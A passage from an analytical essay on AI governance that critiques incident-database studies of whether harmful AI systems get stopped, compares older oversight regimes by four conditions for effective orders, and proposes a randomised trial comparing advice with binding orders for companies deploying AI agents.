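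These categories are less reliable than the exact counts make them appear. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. After allowing for chance, that 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.32, much lower than the scores of the AI graders discussed earlier. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five. The split between legal and technical gaps has no agreement score, and it also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes.

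A more basic problem is that the database contains only publicly reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later. A regulator that quietly stopped a faulty system before it harmed anyone would probably leave no record there. The database therefore can't show what share of dangerous systems get stopped, or whether places with stronger laws have fewer incidents.

It also contains few systems like the insurer's. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agentic systems, and 81 of those caused physical harm. Of the agentic systems, 32% were stopped, compared with 18% of the least autonomous tools. This may be because many of the agentic systems were vehicles, which already need permits that an agency can suspend. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless-car company Pony.ai's permit in 2021. If so, the higher rate would be evidence for permits, though Perez warns that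 the classification by autonomy was among the least reliable.

### Whether incidents trigger existing duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the same database to study whether real failures trigger the duties that laws and guidelines impose after deployment. They started with 1,365 records, kept the relevant ones from 2020 to 2026, and removed cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480.

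They then searched the incident reports for keywords. They counted words about monitoring as evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires, and words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that somebody had withdrawn the system. They found no evidence of the required monitoring in 77.1% of incidents, and no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the incidents they considered serious enough to report under Article 73.

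Those numbers can't show that companies disobeyed the EU Act. The study came out in May 2026, before the Act's general date of application in August and long before the main high-risk duties take effect. Many of the incidents also happened outside the EU. A company could have monitored its system carefully without a journalist mentioning it, and a confidential report to a regulator wouldn't appear in a news story.

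The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, would be a fairer test because it was in force throughout the period. But of the 219 incidents to which Mumtaz and colleagues applied it, 92.2% had too little public evidence for a verdict. The voluntary framework, from NIST, scored best of the three, with high alignment in 48.8% of incidents, so the results don't support their suggestion that binding obligations appear to outperform voluntary ones.

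That score came largely from withdrawals, since 57.5% of incidents showed signs of the system being recalled, suspended or removed. The figure can't be compared directly with Perez's finding that only 20% of systems were stopped, because the studies chose different incidents and counted different events. A company that withdrew its chatbot after the damage was done would count as a success in the first study and a failure in Perez's. Regulators should define what counts as a stop before they compare their own records.

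Organisations detected only 24 of the study's 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of those 24 cases, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the EU monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. But the coders used the method of detection as part of their evidence of monitoring, so some of the gap results from the coding itself. Organisations with good monitoring may also be better run in general, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge.

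A public database will miss many problems that a company finds and fixes privately, so it is also unsurprising that outsiders discovered 95% of the incidents. The study is better evidence about the public record than about companies' conduct. Nobody can use incident reports to judge a law if they don't record whether monitoring existed, who received a report or what changed afterwards.

### Four conditions for a power that works

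The older regimes differ in four ways that could explain their results: whether the duty was clear, whether the overseer had independent information, whether it was willing to use its power, and how serious the consequences of defiance would be.

| Case | Clear duty | Independent information | Willingness to use the power | Cost of defiance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity directives | High: a named flaw and a date | High for internet-facing flaws | High | No fine, but superiors can see delays | More repairs on time than elsewhere, though many late |
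| Silicon Valley Bank | High for the bank; low for when examiners should escalate | High: examiners had access to the bank | Low | High on paper | Urgent findings still open at failure |
| GAO | Usually high | High: its own audits | No power to order | Publicity and pressure from Congress | About three-quarters implemented within four years |
| Oversight Board, single posts | High | High for the post itself | High | Damage to Meta's reputation | Meta generally complies |
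| Oversight Board, policy | Varies | Limited: relies partly on Meta | No power to order | A public explanation | Many adopted at least in part |
| New York City | Low: employers decide if they are covered | Low: mostly complaints | Low | Small fines, rarely a risk | 18 audit reports from 391 employers |

Legal force is not enough by itself to change conduct. New York's employers had a legal duty, and the Federal Reserve had both strong powers over the bank and a duty from Congress to write new standards, but little changed in either case.

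It is also hard to maintain that advice works just as well as a binding order. Advice often succeeds when the recipient agrees with it or can easily follow it, which probably explains much of GAO's record. But organisations that were not bound to fix security flaws could read the same list as federal agencies, and they fixed fewer of the flaws on time. This is the best evidence here that an order adds something to advice, though size and government support may explain part of the gap.

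Large fines don't seem essential either, at least within a government. Federal agencies improved without them, probably because CISA could see which flaws remained unfixed and the agencies' superiors could ask why. A company might respond differently if ignoring an order cost less than obeying it. There is little evidence on this, because none of these regimes combined reliable detection with large fines for private companies.

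The best-fitting explanation is that an order works when the overseer can check compliance for itself and is prepared to act if the order is not obeyed. But there are few cases, and the conditions tend to occur together. The cybersecurity directives had a clear duty, good information and a willing overseer, while New York's law had none of these. Nobody can tell from such cases how much each condition contributed.

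### A comparison that would settle the matter

A regulator could run a trial to separate the effect of an order from the effect of advice. It would inspect several hundred companies that use AI agents for similar work and measure the same things at each, such as the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. It would then randomly assign each company with a moderate weakness to one of three groups. The first would get a private recommendation, the second a recommendation with a published response, and the third a binding order. All three would get the same deadline and the same explanation of the weakness.

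After 60 days, the regulator would test each company again rather than rely on the company's own account. If 40% of companies corrected the weakness after advice and 55% after an order, a trial with about 175 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Edwards found the same 15-point gap between bound and unbound organisations. Comparing the first two groups would show what publicity adds. The trial would have to exclude serious dangers, because it would be wrong to only advise a company whose agent was sending money to fraudsters.

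Few regulators supervise that many similar companies, and some would have legal difficulty treating them differently. A staggered start would be easier. A regulator could apply a new duty to a randomly chosen half of the companies six months before the rest, then compare the two groups' error rates over those six months.

The EU's timetable offers a rougher version of this, because high-risk agents already on the market in December 2027 stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Regulators could compare agents just inside and just outside the rules if they collected the same measurements from both. Companies might complicate the comparison by delaying updates to keep their exemption, so regulators would also need to record when each update was ready. Above all, they would have to start measuring before December 2027, because without a baseline they couldn't tell whether the law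 had improved the agents it covered or those agents were already better.
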